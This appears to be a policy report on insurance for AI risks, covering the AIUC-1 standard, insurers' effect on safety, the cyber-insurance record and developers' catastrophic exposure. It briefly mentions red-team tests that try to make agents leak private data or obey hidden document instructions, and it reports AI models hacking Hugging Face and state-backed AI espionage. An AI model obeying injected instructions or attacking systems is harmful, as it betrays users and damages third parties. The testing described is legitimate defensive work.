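AIUC combines insurance with its own safety standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reports that it launched with $15m from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, where AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work. Its best-known customer is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, ElevenLabs says it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy for voice agents and credits the cover to "leading insurers". It doesn't name them, so an outsider can't tell who would pay a claim.

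Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold its aiSure policy since 2018. The policy pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed level, even if no one has sued.

| Seller | Who is insured | For what | Limit per customer | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Companies with AI agents, such as ElevenLabs | Losses from agents' actions | $50m | Unnamed insurers, in ElevenLabs' case |
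| Armilla | Companies that use or sell AI | Errors, invented output, poor performance, breaches of regulation | $25m | Insurers including Chaucer and Axis |
| Munich Re | Companies with a defined AI system | Performance below an agreed level | – | Munich Re |
| Testudo | Medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI | Outsiders' claims over AI output | $9.25m | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |

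Established insurers are also adding AI cover to existing products. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. It added similar cover to its IP policy in September (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). In November, the cyber insurer Cowbell launched a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized companies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

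These policies don't yet replace the coverage that the exclusions remove. When ISO addressed cyber risk in its standard forms, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. As of August 2026, Rosanes found no such replacement for AI among "admitted" products, meaning those sold by state-licensed insurers.

### From application to claim

Underwriting starts with an application. The insurer needs to know which model the customer uses, what the system may do without a person's approval, and what has gone wrong before. Beazley, a London insurer, now asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. The questions resemble those in a vendor questionnaire, but a false answer can cost the customer more, because an insurer may be able to cancel the policy or refuse a claim over an important misstatement.

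Some insurers use more than the application to assess risk. Armilla evaluates customers' models, and Munich Re evaluates a system before insuring its performance. Insurance Times reports that Testudo relies on litigation data. This data is a sensible guide to the claims a business using a chatbot is likely to face, such as copyright and privacy claims, but it includes little about harms that nobody has sued over yet, such as those from a model that can help with weapons.

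The insurer then sets conditions and a price. It might exclude one use of the system, require a person to approve large payments, or raise the deductible. AI risk is harder to price than most risks because there is so little history, and the losses so far vary too widely to give an underwriter a useful average. CSIS notes that false output from a chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5bn.

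After an insurer sells a policy, the risk can change without the customer doing anything, for example when a developer updates the model. Monitoring is meant to deal with this. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to watch every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor had only just raised $10m in October, so it has no track record yet.

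The evidence a customer needs after a loss depends on the policy. Testudo's policy applies only if an outsider brings a claim, and the customer will probably need logs of what the AI produced. Munich Re's depends mainly on the AI's measured performance. For example, a lender and Munich Re might agree that a mortgage-screening tool should be right 95% of the time. If it is right only 91% of the time, the policy pays out, and the lender doesn't have to show that anyone was negligent.

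### AIUC-1 as a test before cover

AIUC-1 is the clearest public example of a safety standard tied to an insurance policy. Its six parts cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, some required and others optional.

Certification has two main parts. The first is a set of more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, modelled on real incidents. Testers might, for example, try to make an agent reveal private data or follow instructions hidden in a document. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes quarterly updates to keep up with new threats. The second part is an audit of the company's policies and operations, which the British standards body BSI carries out, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. An insurer can then use the results to decide whether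 to offer cover. ElevenLabs says it got its policy this way.

AIUC-1 covers more than the audit reports that buyers usually accept. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, gives the example of one customer's data leaking into an AI agent's work for another. A SOC 2 audit checks only whether the underlying systems keep the data apart, while AIUC-1 also covers whether the agent does.

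Two of the 49 controls specifically address severe harm to outsiders. F001 concerns cyber misuse, such as writing malware or planning an attack, and F002 concerns catastrophic misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, a product for enforcing both, detects and blocks such content. The AI-CAIQ and HECVAT questionnaires have nothing comparable.

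But passing F002 doesn't make the underlying model safe. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that AIUC-1 evaluates specific agent deployments. A furniture shop's agent could pass by refusing every question about pathogens, while the same model answers those questions in another product. The shop would need a good filter, but the model's developer might not have to do anything. Neither control covers theft of the model's weights.

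AIUC's position also creates conflicting incentives. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative of one small company. AIUC gains when more companies get certified, so it has a reason to keep the tests passable. The insurers that pay the claims would want harder tests, but mainly for harms that their policies cover. BSI's involvement helps, but an outside auditor checks only whether a company meets the standard, not whether the standard is strict enough.

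### An illustrative premium

How much an insurer's discount could pay for depends on the size of the premium. In an example with invented numbers, a company's AI customer-service agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1.5m loss, so the expected loss is $30,000 a year. The insurer also has to pay its staff, brokers and testers, and earn a return on the money it sets aside for bad years. If these take 40% of the premium, the remaining 60% has to cover the expected loss, so the premium is $30,000 ÷ 0.6, or $50,000.

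Now suppose a new control halves the chance of the loss to 1%. The expected loss falls to $15,000 and the premium to $25,000, which saves the company $25,000 a year. If the control costs $200,000 a year, the saving covers an eighth of it. Even if $200,000 is a one-off cost, the company needs eight years to recover it, and by then it will probably have replaced the agent.

That assumes the insurer believes the control works as well as it does. With so little data, a cautious underwriter might assume that the control cuts the chance only from 2% to 1.8%. The premium would then fall to $45,000, a saving of only $5,000.

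The discount alone would pay for a control that costs $200,000 a year only if the premium started at $400,000 or more. A $400,000 premium would be the price of insuring a 2% chance of a $12m loss. A company with a smaller risk needs another reason to adopt the control, such as keeping customers who would otherwise leave. In this example, keeping them would have to be worth at least $175,000 a year. This helps explain why companies promote AIUC-1 as a sales aid as well as a route to insurance. *New Framework Support* (2026), from the compliance software seller Drata, presents the standard as a way to speed up slow purchasing.

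Whether such conditions actually reduce harm is a separate question, since a discount can also reward paperwork.

### How a deployer's policy could reach a developer

A deployer's policy covers losses from using AI, while a developer's covers losses from the AI it makes. Testudo sells to deployers. AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, has offered an AI extension to its cyber policy since 2024, but only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not to those that use services such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can ask a company that controls its model for training records and test results, which a company that uses someone else's model often doesn't have. ElevenLabs fits both categories, because it makes the technology and its policy covers agents that its customers deploy. The largest developers can't buy nearly enough cover for the lawsuits they face, so pressure through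 their customers' policies may matter more.

That pressure would work much like a flow-down clause. An insurer might agree to cover a clinic's AI booking agent only if the clinic keeps logs, shows recent test results and gets a week's notice before the model changes. The clinic would need the same promise from its software supplier, which would need it from the developer. If the developer refuses, the clinic can pay a higher premium, go without cover or find another supplier. Businesses that no regulator checks also buy insurance, so a hairdresser using the same agent could face the same conditions.

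Liability caps protect the developer from its customers' insurers too. After paying a claim, an insurer can often try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but it can't recover more than its customer could have. Under OpenAI's standard business terms, that is at most what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. (Copyright is an important exception, because OpenAI and several other developers promise to cover customers' intellectual property claims.)

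Insurers could have more influence by charging different premiums for different models. Suppose a developer could build the $200,000 control from the premium example once for all its customers. Each deployer would save $25,000 a year, so eight would together save as much as the control costs, and 1,000 would save $25m. But these savings would go to the deployers, and the developer would benefit only if the lower premiums won it more customers or let it charge more.

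To set such prices, an insurer would have to know which models are safer, and that is getting harder for the most capable ones. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found in a June 2026 analysis, cited by CSIS, that insurers can't properly evaluate the newest models because developers restrict access to some of them and many public tests have become too easy. It concluded that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

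## Whether insurance makes policyholders more careful

An insurer makes a company safer only if it gets the company to take precautions it would otherwise have skipped. Those precautions have to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care because they have less to lose from an accident. Scholars of insurance law disagree about how often insurers manage this. The closest precedent for AI is cyber insurance, where insurers have been trying for more than 20 years with mostly disappointing results.

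### The dispute over insurers as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government. An insurer, unlike a government agency, loses money when it misjudges a risk. Insurers also see thousands of claims and can turn a vague legal duty to take care into a list of specific precautions. If each precaution earns a discount, customers will take the ones that cost them less than the discount.

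The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the article, gives the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. If many cars have one, thieves become warier of stealing any car, so each transmitter also protects other people's cars. Drivers have no reason to pay for that wider benefit, but an insurer that covers many of the cars in a city gains from it. Insurers often take 20% off the premium of a driver who installs one.

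Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of what insurers do to encourage care only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. For example, a deductible gives the customer a reason to be careful, but the customer would have had that reason without insurance. They also doubted that competition helps. As Trout summarises the argument, an insurer may spend money on making a customer safer, then lose that customer to a rival that spent nothing and offers a lower premium.

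Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how common this is, and so about whether a government should count on it.

### Trout's framework

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when each side is right. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research.

The efficient level of care is the point at which spending another dollar on precautions would prevent only a dollar's worth of harm. In principle, policyholders can still take this much care. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) describes an ideal outcome in which people who might cause harm have insurance and still take every precaution worth its cost.

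In practice, many companies take too little care even without insurance. Trout calls the causes distortions. One is being judgment-proof, or having too few assets to pay for the harm one might cause. Others are:

- competition, which can make a company put its money into winning customers instead of safety research that its rivals could copy;
- financial trouble, because a company that may run out of money next year has little reason to worry about an accident five years away;
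- the hope of a government bailout;
- overconfidence, which Trout considers common among the founders of technology start-ups.

Insurance then lowers care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's own efforts raise it. Those efforts go beyond discounts. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff list seven ways in which insurers act like regulators, including how they write contracts, handle claims, fund research and deal with public officials.

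The table illustrates this for a hypothetical company choosing between two insurers, with yearly safety spending as a rough measure of care.

| | Strict insurer | Lax insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient spending | $10m | $10m |
| Spending without insurance | $6m | $6m |
| Spending after moral hazard | $4m | $4m |
| Spending after the insurer's efforts | $7m | $5m |
| Change compared with no insurance | +$1m | −$1m |

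The strict insurer produces a net regulatory effect, although the company still spends $3m too little. The lax insurer also helps by getting the company to spend $5m instead of $4m, but the company would have been more careful without insurance. This is the damage control that Abraham and Schwarcz describe. If the company had been spending the efficient $10m before buying insurance, even the best insurer could only have restored that level. Insurers can therefore do the most good where companies had poor incentives before they were insured.

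Whether an insurer is strict or lax with policyholders depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and the market. Insurers put more work into a few large customers than into many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100m get a disproportionate share of attention. Insurers also work harder on catastrophic risks. When losses are small and frequent, an insurer can sell cheap policies, wait for claims and adjust its prices, but waiting could bankrupt an insurer that covers disasters.

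Specialist insurers tend to be better than general ones at making policyholders more careful, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, do best. A mutual's customers keep the savings from accidents they avoid, and they have reason to watch each other. An insurer with few competitors can also expect to keep the customers it makes safer. But when courts judge a company's conduct by comparing it with normal practice in its industry, a dominant insurer may prefer that nobody improves on that practice, because that would make the rest of its customers look negligent.

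The law also affects whether insurers try to prevent harm. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its customers avoid blame for it, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. Trout concludes that insurance works best under clear, strict liability, where a company has to pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. Lawyers then have less to dispute, so prevention becomes the better investment.

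### Evidence from drivers, polluters and factories

Trout cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia of car insurance and traffic deaths as strong evidence of moral hazard. But there is also evidence that insurers can get people to drive more safely. Jin and Vasserman studied US drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, but those who did also became 30% safer once they were monitored.

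Studies of pollution fit Trout's view that insurers try harder to prevent large losses. Insurance seems to have made some companies more careless about small, frequent pollution and others slightly more careful at best. But the studies Trout cites find that insurance reduced overall harm from rarer and more serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from underground storage tanks.

Workers' compensation is probably the best-known case in which insurers may have made a whole industry safer. In the 1910s, US law began to make employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and states came to require employers to carry insurance. Insurers' inspectors and safety engineers worked to reduce injuries, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout.

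That fall doesn't prove much by itself. The law gave employers a reason to prevent injuries even if their insurers did nothing, and machinery was improving. The Depression and the Second World War also changed who was working and what they did. The evidence is better for experience rating, the practice of raising or lowering an employer's premium according to its own injury record. Ben-Shahar and Logue report some direct evidence that it improved safety, especially at larger firms.

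The effect was stronger at large firms than at small ones, which suggests that premiums changed employers' behaviour. A large factory has enough injuries each year for its premium to follow its record closely, while a small workshop may go years without an injury. The law and the new machinery reached firms of both sizes, so neither easily explains the difference. But large firms could also more easily afford their own safety engineers, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

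Factory injuries are among the easiest risks to insure because they are frequent, hard to hide and similar from one year to the next. Cyberattacks have none of these traits, so they are a better guide to insuring AI.

### The record of cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope, as described in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts for them and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could.

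Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call cyber insurance a thriving $16.5bn business in the United States alone and expect AI insurance to develop in a similar way. But Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurance has done little to improve customers' security.

Part of the problem is that insurers judge a customer's security mainly by questionnaire. A company might truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. But it might still have a forgotten account that an intruder can enter with only a password. Because insurers learn so little from the answers, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that improves its security therefore sees little or no change in its premium.

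Ben-Shahar and Logue partly defend questionnaires. An insurer can accept every answer at first and investigate only the customers who later make a claim. If 20 out of 1,000 customers make a claim, the insurer avoids 980 investigations, and the others still have a reason to be honest because they could lose their cover over a false answer. This works well against lies but less well against the forgotten account, because that company believed its answer.

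Insurers' price filings suggest that even where discounts exist, they are small. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) used 26 pricing formulas from all the cyber insurance filings in California, excluding off-the-shelf policies whose price didn't depend on revenue, industry or security. For an information company with $40m in revenue, it gives a premium of $3,630 and discounts of up to 25%.

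The biggest discount was therefore worth about $900 a year. If the company had 200 employees and a more secure login system cost $3 a month for each of them, the system would cost $7,200 a year, about eight times the discount. The real incentive may have been even weaker, because the sample left out the policies with the least flexible prices, and a filing shows which discounts a formula allows but not how often customers got them.

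The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Securing the Private Sector* (2019) that insurers had not used premiums to encourage better security because they had too little data on which products and habits helped. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, instead presents cyber insurance as a model, saying that safeguards lower premiums, but it gives no figures.

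### What changed after the ransomware losses

In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge in claims over ransomware, attacks in which criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers responded by doubling or tripling premiums for many customers.

Insurers have also become stricter about whom they cover. Trout says they now agree on requiring certain defences, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack. They have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly form. However, Schwarcz and Wolff wrote a few months earlier that many insurers still relied on questionnaires to avoid annoying clients. Trout also cites a 2021 study in which Talesh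 and Cunningham found that new data and technology had barely changed insurers' behaviour, though the study may predate much of the scanning.

Coverage requirements are the best evidence that cyber insurers have changed companies' behavior. A company that would ignore a $900 discount may well install a new login system if no insurer will cover it otherwise. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard across industry.

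That probably gives insurers too much credit. Companies could read about ransomware attacks in the news and had their own reasons to want better defences. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) also notes that regulation played a more active role in cybersecurity after an attack on a major US oil pipeline. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare companies whose insurers imposed the requirement with similar companies whose insurers didn't.

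It is even harder to show that the required defences led to fewer claims. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which defences work best, and that even their own claims records don't always show what defences a company had when it was attacked.

Lawyers are one reason for the gaps. In 2015 the average company that suffered a data breach spent $1.07m on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. Insurers therefore often bring in lawyers early, and the lawyers may not want a written record of what went wrong, because people suing the company could use it in court. In some cases lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company. This may reduce the damages the insurer pays, but the company may never learn how the intruder got in.

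Trout accepts this criticism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for building an AI insurance market, also accepts it and says there is no reason to expect AI insurance to avoid the problem. The same problem occurs outside technology. Trout cites research by Talesh on insurance against discrimination claims, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating their staff better.

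Ransomware insurance may also have encouraged criminals. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that ransoms paid by insurers fund more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, which lead more companies to buy insurance. Each company may be right to pay to get its files back, even though its payment makes attacks on others more likely.

Trout's main defence of cyber insurers is that they price risk well overall. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, the industry's losses came to only 32.4% of premiums. This loss ratio jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic, and has since come back down. But the ratio only measures whether insurers charge enough. An insurer that charges a customer $10,000 and expects $8,000 in claims can cut its ratio from 80% to 40% by doubling the premium, without making the customer any safer. Trout acknowledges that good overall pricing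 is little evidence that insurers can tell one customer's risk from another's.

Moral hazard may have been modest in cyber insurance because insurers kept policy limits low. A company with $1m of cover still has a strong reason to prevent a breach that would cost it $10m. Abraham and Schwarcz (2021) warned in *Courting Disaster* that competition was making low limits harder to maintain. If limits rise, insurers will have to do more just to keep customers as careful as before.

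### Whether AI insurers can do better

AI insurers have little data on past losses. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents and have good reasons to keep quiet about them. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Self-driving cars are an exception, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, because crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study.

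Trout finds this objection overrated, since no new risk comes with a history of losses. Insurers can also test an AI system by attacking it, which is much cheaper and safer than stress-testing a nuclear plant. This is a real advantage, but it gives insurers only part of what they need to set a premium. If an AI agent leaks private data in 2 of 1,000 simulated attacks, the insurer still needs to know how many attacks the agent will face in a year and what each leak would cost.

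The speed at which models change is a more serious problem, and Trout agrees. A developer may replace a model several times during a one-year policy, and a precaution that worked on the old version may fail on the new one. Still, multi-factor authentication shows that some precautions last. An AI insurer could require policyholders to have a person approve any payment above $10,000, which would limit losses whichever model the agent used. Insurers can probably help most by requiring precautions like this. But the deployer takes these precautions, and the company that trained the model doesn't have to do anything.

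Insurers also have trouble seeing what they cover. According to CSIS, they can't tell which models their customers run, how those customers use them or whether their claimed safeguards exist. A scan from outside can find a server with out-of-date software, but an insurer needs the company's help to learn what an AI agent inside it has permission to do. A 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association found that generative AI failed three of insurers' nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable, and met five others only with difficulty.

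The gap is widest for the leading developers. In *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, the founders ruled them out as customers because such companies are mostly large enough to do without outside insurance and understand the risk much better than an insurer could. The founders decided to look instead for start-ups that build products on top of language models.

Competition among insurers could encourage or discourage precautions. If an insurer can check a precaution cheaply, competition should push it to offer a discount for taking that precaution, as Ben-Shahar and Logue expect. If checking is slow and expensive, customers may prefer an insurer that skips it. For instance, one insurer might charge $45,000 to cover an AI customer-service agent and require two weeks of tests, while another charges $50,000 and requires only a short form. A company in a hurry to launch might pay the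 extra $5,000. Schwarcz and Wolff say that brokers and clients already put this kind of pressure on cyber insurers.

Insurers are therefore most likely to improve narrow uses of AI whose results they can measure. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that performance guarantees, like Munich Re's, can work for these uses. They don't think the same is true of general-purpose models, which people use in ways that neither the insurer nor the developer can predict.

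### Evidence from AI insurers so far

Good evidence that an AI insurer has changed a customer's conduct would show what the insurer asked for and what the customer did before and afterwards. The best-known examples lack such evidence. ElevenLabs went through AIUC-1 testing before it got its policy, but it may already have had the safeguards needed to pass. Harbor plans to block AI agents' bad actions, which would directly reduce losses, but the start-up is too new to have a track record.

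Insurance sellers' arguments rely heavily on history. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece by Trout and others in Transformer, starts with Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company of 1752, which encouraged people in Philadelphia to build in brick. That shows insurers can change how people build houses, but it is weak evidence about AI, because an inspector can look at a house and it stays the same for decades, while AI software changes every few months.

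AIUC and its competitors could fairly easily produce better evidence by publishing how often customers fail a first round of testing, what they fix before the second, and how many claims they make afterwards compared with similar untested companies. Even the first two would show whether testing leads to repairs or mainly rewards companies that were already careful.

### Rules in advance, or better insurance

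Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should set rules in advance instead of relying on lawsuits and insurers after something goes wrong. They want companies to report AI harms and to test and audit their systems early on. They admit that regulators will struggle with many of the same problems as insurers, since nobody is sure which safeguards work, but a regulator can at least force companies to disclose what happened.

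Schwarcz and Wolff's main example is cybersecurity. The United States didn't pass a broad law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, partly because officials had hoped insurers would collect the data. They prefer the approach of California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards. The law relies little on financial penalties, which it caps at $1m even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

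The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has published both sides of the argument. Its *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), on the more hopeful side, argues that premiums tied to safety standards can reward careful companies. In a reply the institute also published, Trout argues that insurers can be useful without precise prices, because they can refuse to cover companies that don't meet a minimum standard. And even a premium based only on a company's size makes it more expensive to deploy AI widely, which might slow companies that are racing each other.

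The point about minimum standards is convincing, given what cyber insurers did after the ransomware losses, but the point about size is weaker at today's prices. Trout puts typical premiums for technology E&O insurance at 0.3–3% of the policy limit, so the invented developer from earlier sections, with $100m in revenue and a $50m policy, would pay between $150,000 and $1.5m a year. If doubling its sales also doubled its premium, it would pay at most another $1.5m to earn another $100m, which would hardly slow its growth. Premiums would have to be many times higher to slow it much, as they might be for catastrophe cover.

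Trout and the sceptics disagree less about disclosure. Trout also supports S.B. 53's reporting requirements, and says that laws requiring companies to report data breaches pushed cyber insurers to prevent harm instead of hiding it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a government database to which companies could report AI incidents anonymously. The paper also warns against giving companies blanket immunity from lawsuits in exchange for passing a safety standard, because a certified company would then have less to lose from an accident and less need for an insurer to monitor it.

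## Catastrophic losses and the developers' own insurance

Insurers have the most trouble covering the developers that could cause the largest losses. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than any single insurer could pay. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the same might be true of "the insurance industry in the aggregate".

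### What Anthropic told investors

Companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over an omitted risk. So the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down.

Anthropic said that insurers may lack both the money and the expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* reports that the company also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

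Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which put no limit on what it might have to pay. Suppose a customer pays a developer $100,000 a year and an author sues the customer for $5m over text the model wrote. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the developer owes at most $100,000. If an uncapped indemnity covers the claim, the developer could owe the full $5m, and hundreds of customers might face similar claims at once. Uncapped indemnities therefore give a developer a strong reason to prevent the claims they cover, but the standard indemnities that CSIS describes leave out injuries, fraud and cyberattacks.

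Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance policies didn't fully pay for its $1.5bn copyright settlement. CSIS describes the settlement as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet, which suggests that insurers paid little or none of it.

### OpenAI's cover and self-insurance

OpenAI has bought up to $300m of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. The figure comes from unnamed people familiar with the policy. If it is right, the cover would have paid for a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. By comparison, a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for its property or injuries to its workers.

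Both developers have reportedly also looked into captives, which are insurers that companies set up to insure themselves. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. Putting $500m into a captive would set that money aside for claims, but it wouldn't increase the total available to victims, because the money already belonged to the developer.

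A captive creates little moral hazard because the developer still bears its own losses. But it gives no outsider a reason to check the developer's safety unless it passes some of the risk to a reinsurer. Naik (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* that captives are also becoming popular for AI data centres. These captives cover physical risks to the sites, so they wouldn't help someone harmed by a model.

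### Why insurers offer so little cover

An insurer normally relies on its customers not all having accidents in the same year. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1m loss, so it expects to pay $10m a year. If the losses are independent, a $20m reserve will be too small in fewer than one year in 500. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and the losses come from a fault in that model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other. It still pays $10m a year on average, but now it needs a $1bn reserve.

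Investors who provide the reserve want a return for risking it. If they want 8% a year, the return costs $1.6m in the first case and $80m in the second. Ignoring the insurer's other expenses, each company's premium rises from $11,600 to $90,000, though its own expected loss is still $10,000.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS thinks this makes AI harder to insure than cyberattacks, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to every other company with the same software. The difference is probably one of degree, because ordinary software can also fail at many companies at once, as CSIS notes it did in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

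Insurers also can't tell how likely a catastrophic fault is, because no AI model has yet caused a loss on that scale. Generative AI failed insurability tests in the Geneva Association's assessment, including the one on the largest possible loss.

Policy limits let an insurer take on part of a risk like this without knowing how bad it could get. For example, an insurer with $2bn in capital might risk at most 2% of it, or $40m, on any one customer. A developer that wanted $3bn of cover would then need 75 such insurers. Many of them would also insure businesses that use the developer's models, so a serious fault in the models would bring them claims from both the developer and those businesses.

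Even a policy with a high limit may exclude the worst events. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and failures of infrastructure such as the power grid or the internet, because either could hit most of an insurer's customers at once. Since 2023, Lloyd's has also required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

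Governments already use AI in cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state actor had used AI to run an espionage campaign. Espionage might not trigger the war and infrastructure exclusions, but sabotage could. If a government's hackers used a model to shut down a regional power grid, a shop that lost a week's sales might get nothing from its own insurer because of the infrastructure exclusion. If the shop sued the developer, the developer's insurer could cite the war exclusion.

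### Who pays for a $10bn loss

Suppose a developer with $1bn in assets causes a $10bn loss and is legally liable for all of it. Without insurance, it pays $1bn and the victims bear the other $9bn. If it has $3bn of insurance, the victims still bear $6bn, and neither the developer nor its insurer had a financial reason to prevent that part of the loss.

The table shows how this affects spending on safety, assuming that the accident has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and that a safeguard would halve that chance.

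| | No insurance | $3bn of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $1bn | $1bn |
| Insurer pays | $0 | $3bn |
| Victims bear | $9bn | $6bn |
| Safeguard's yearly value to the developer | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Safeguard's yearly value to the insurer | $0 | $7.5m |
| Safeguard's yearly value to possible victims | $22.5m | $15m |

The safeguard prevents $25m of expected harm a year. It is worth only $2.5m a year to the developer without insurance, but $10m a year with insurance and a premium that fully reflects the lower risk. Insurance would therefore make the safeguard worthwhile for the developer if it cost $8m a year but not if it cost $12m, although either cost is much less than the harm prevented. At $12m, the developer would need more than $3.8bn of cover for the safeguard to be worthwhile.

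Insurance could also make the developer less careful about smaller accidents. A $2bn accident would cost the developer $1bn without insurance but nothing with the $3bn policy, unless the policy had a deductible.

Developers have reasons besides money to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects. But that duty doesn't determine how much the company should spend on a safeguard.

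The example fits a small developer better than a leading one. Trout found that the largest developers aren't clearly judgment-proof for losses that insurers could cover. Anthropic had $131bn on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz, enough to pay for a $10bn loss 13 times over. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800bn of computing, so its suppliers might compete with victims for the money. For Anthropic, $3bn of insurance would hardly change what victims could collect. Its main benefit would be to give an outside company a reason to check Anthropic's safety.

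Only a much larger disaster would clearly make Anthropic judgment-proof. The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16tn. Anthropic's $131bn is less than 1% of that, but private insurers couldn't pay for such a disaster either. Insurance therefore adds the most money when insurers can pay for an accident but the developer can't, which is more often true of smaller developers.

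### Why insurance depends on liability

A liability insurer has little reason to prevent harm that no court would hold its customer responsible for. If the victims in the $10bn example had only a one-in-four chance of winning in court, the safeguard's combined value to the developer and its insurer would fall from $10m a year to $2.5m.

Victims may struggle to prove causation. An attacker might use two companies' models and some ordinary hacking tools to break into a hospital, and the hospital would have to show that one particular model was decisive. The best evidence may be in logs that only the developer holds. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face then asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100m worth of computing to build defences. No contract between the companies required either, and OpenAI hadn't agreed when CSIS published its report.

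Fault is also difficult to prove. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts haven't settled what that means in training or releasing a model. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic has warned investors that it isn't clear who is responsible when an agent causes harm while acting for a user. Because of that uncertainty, a developer could face huge claims or none, which makes the risk hard for an insurer to price.

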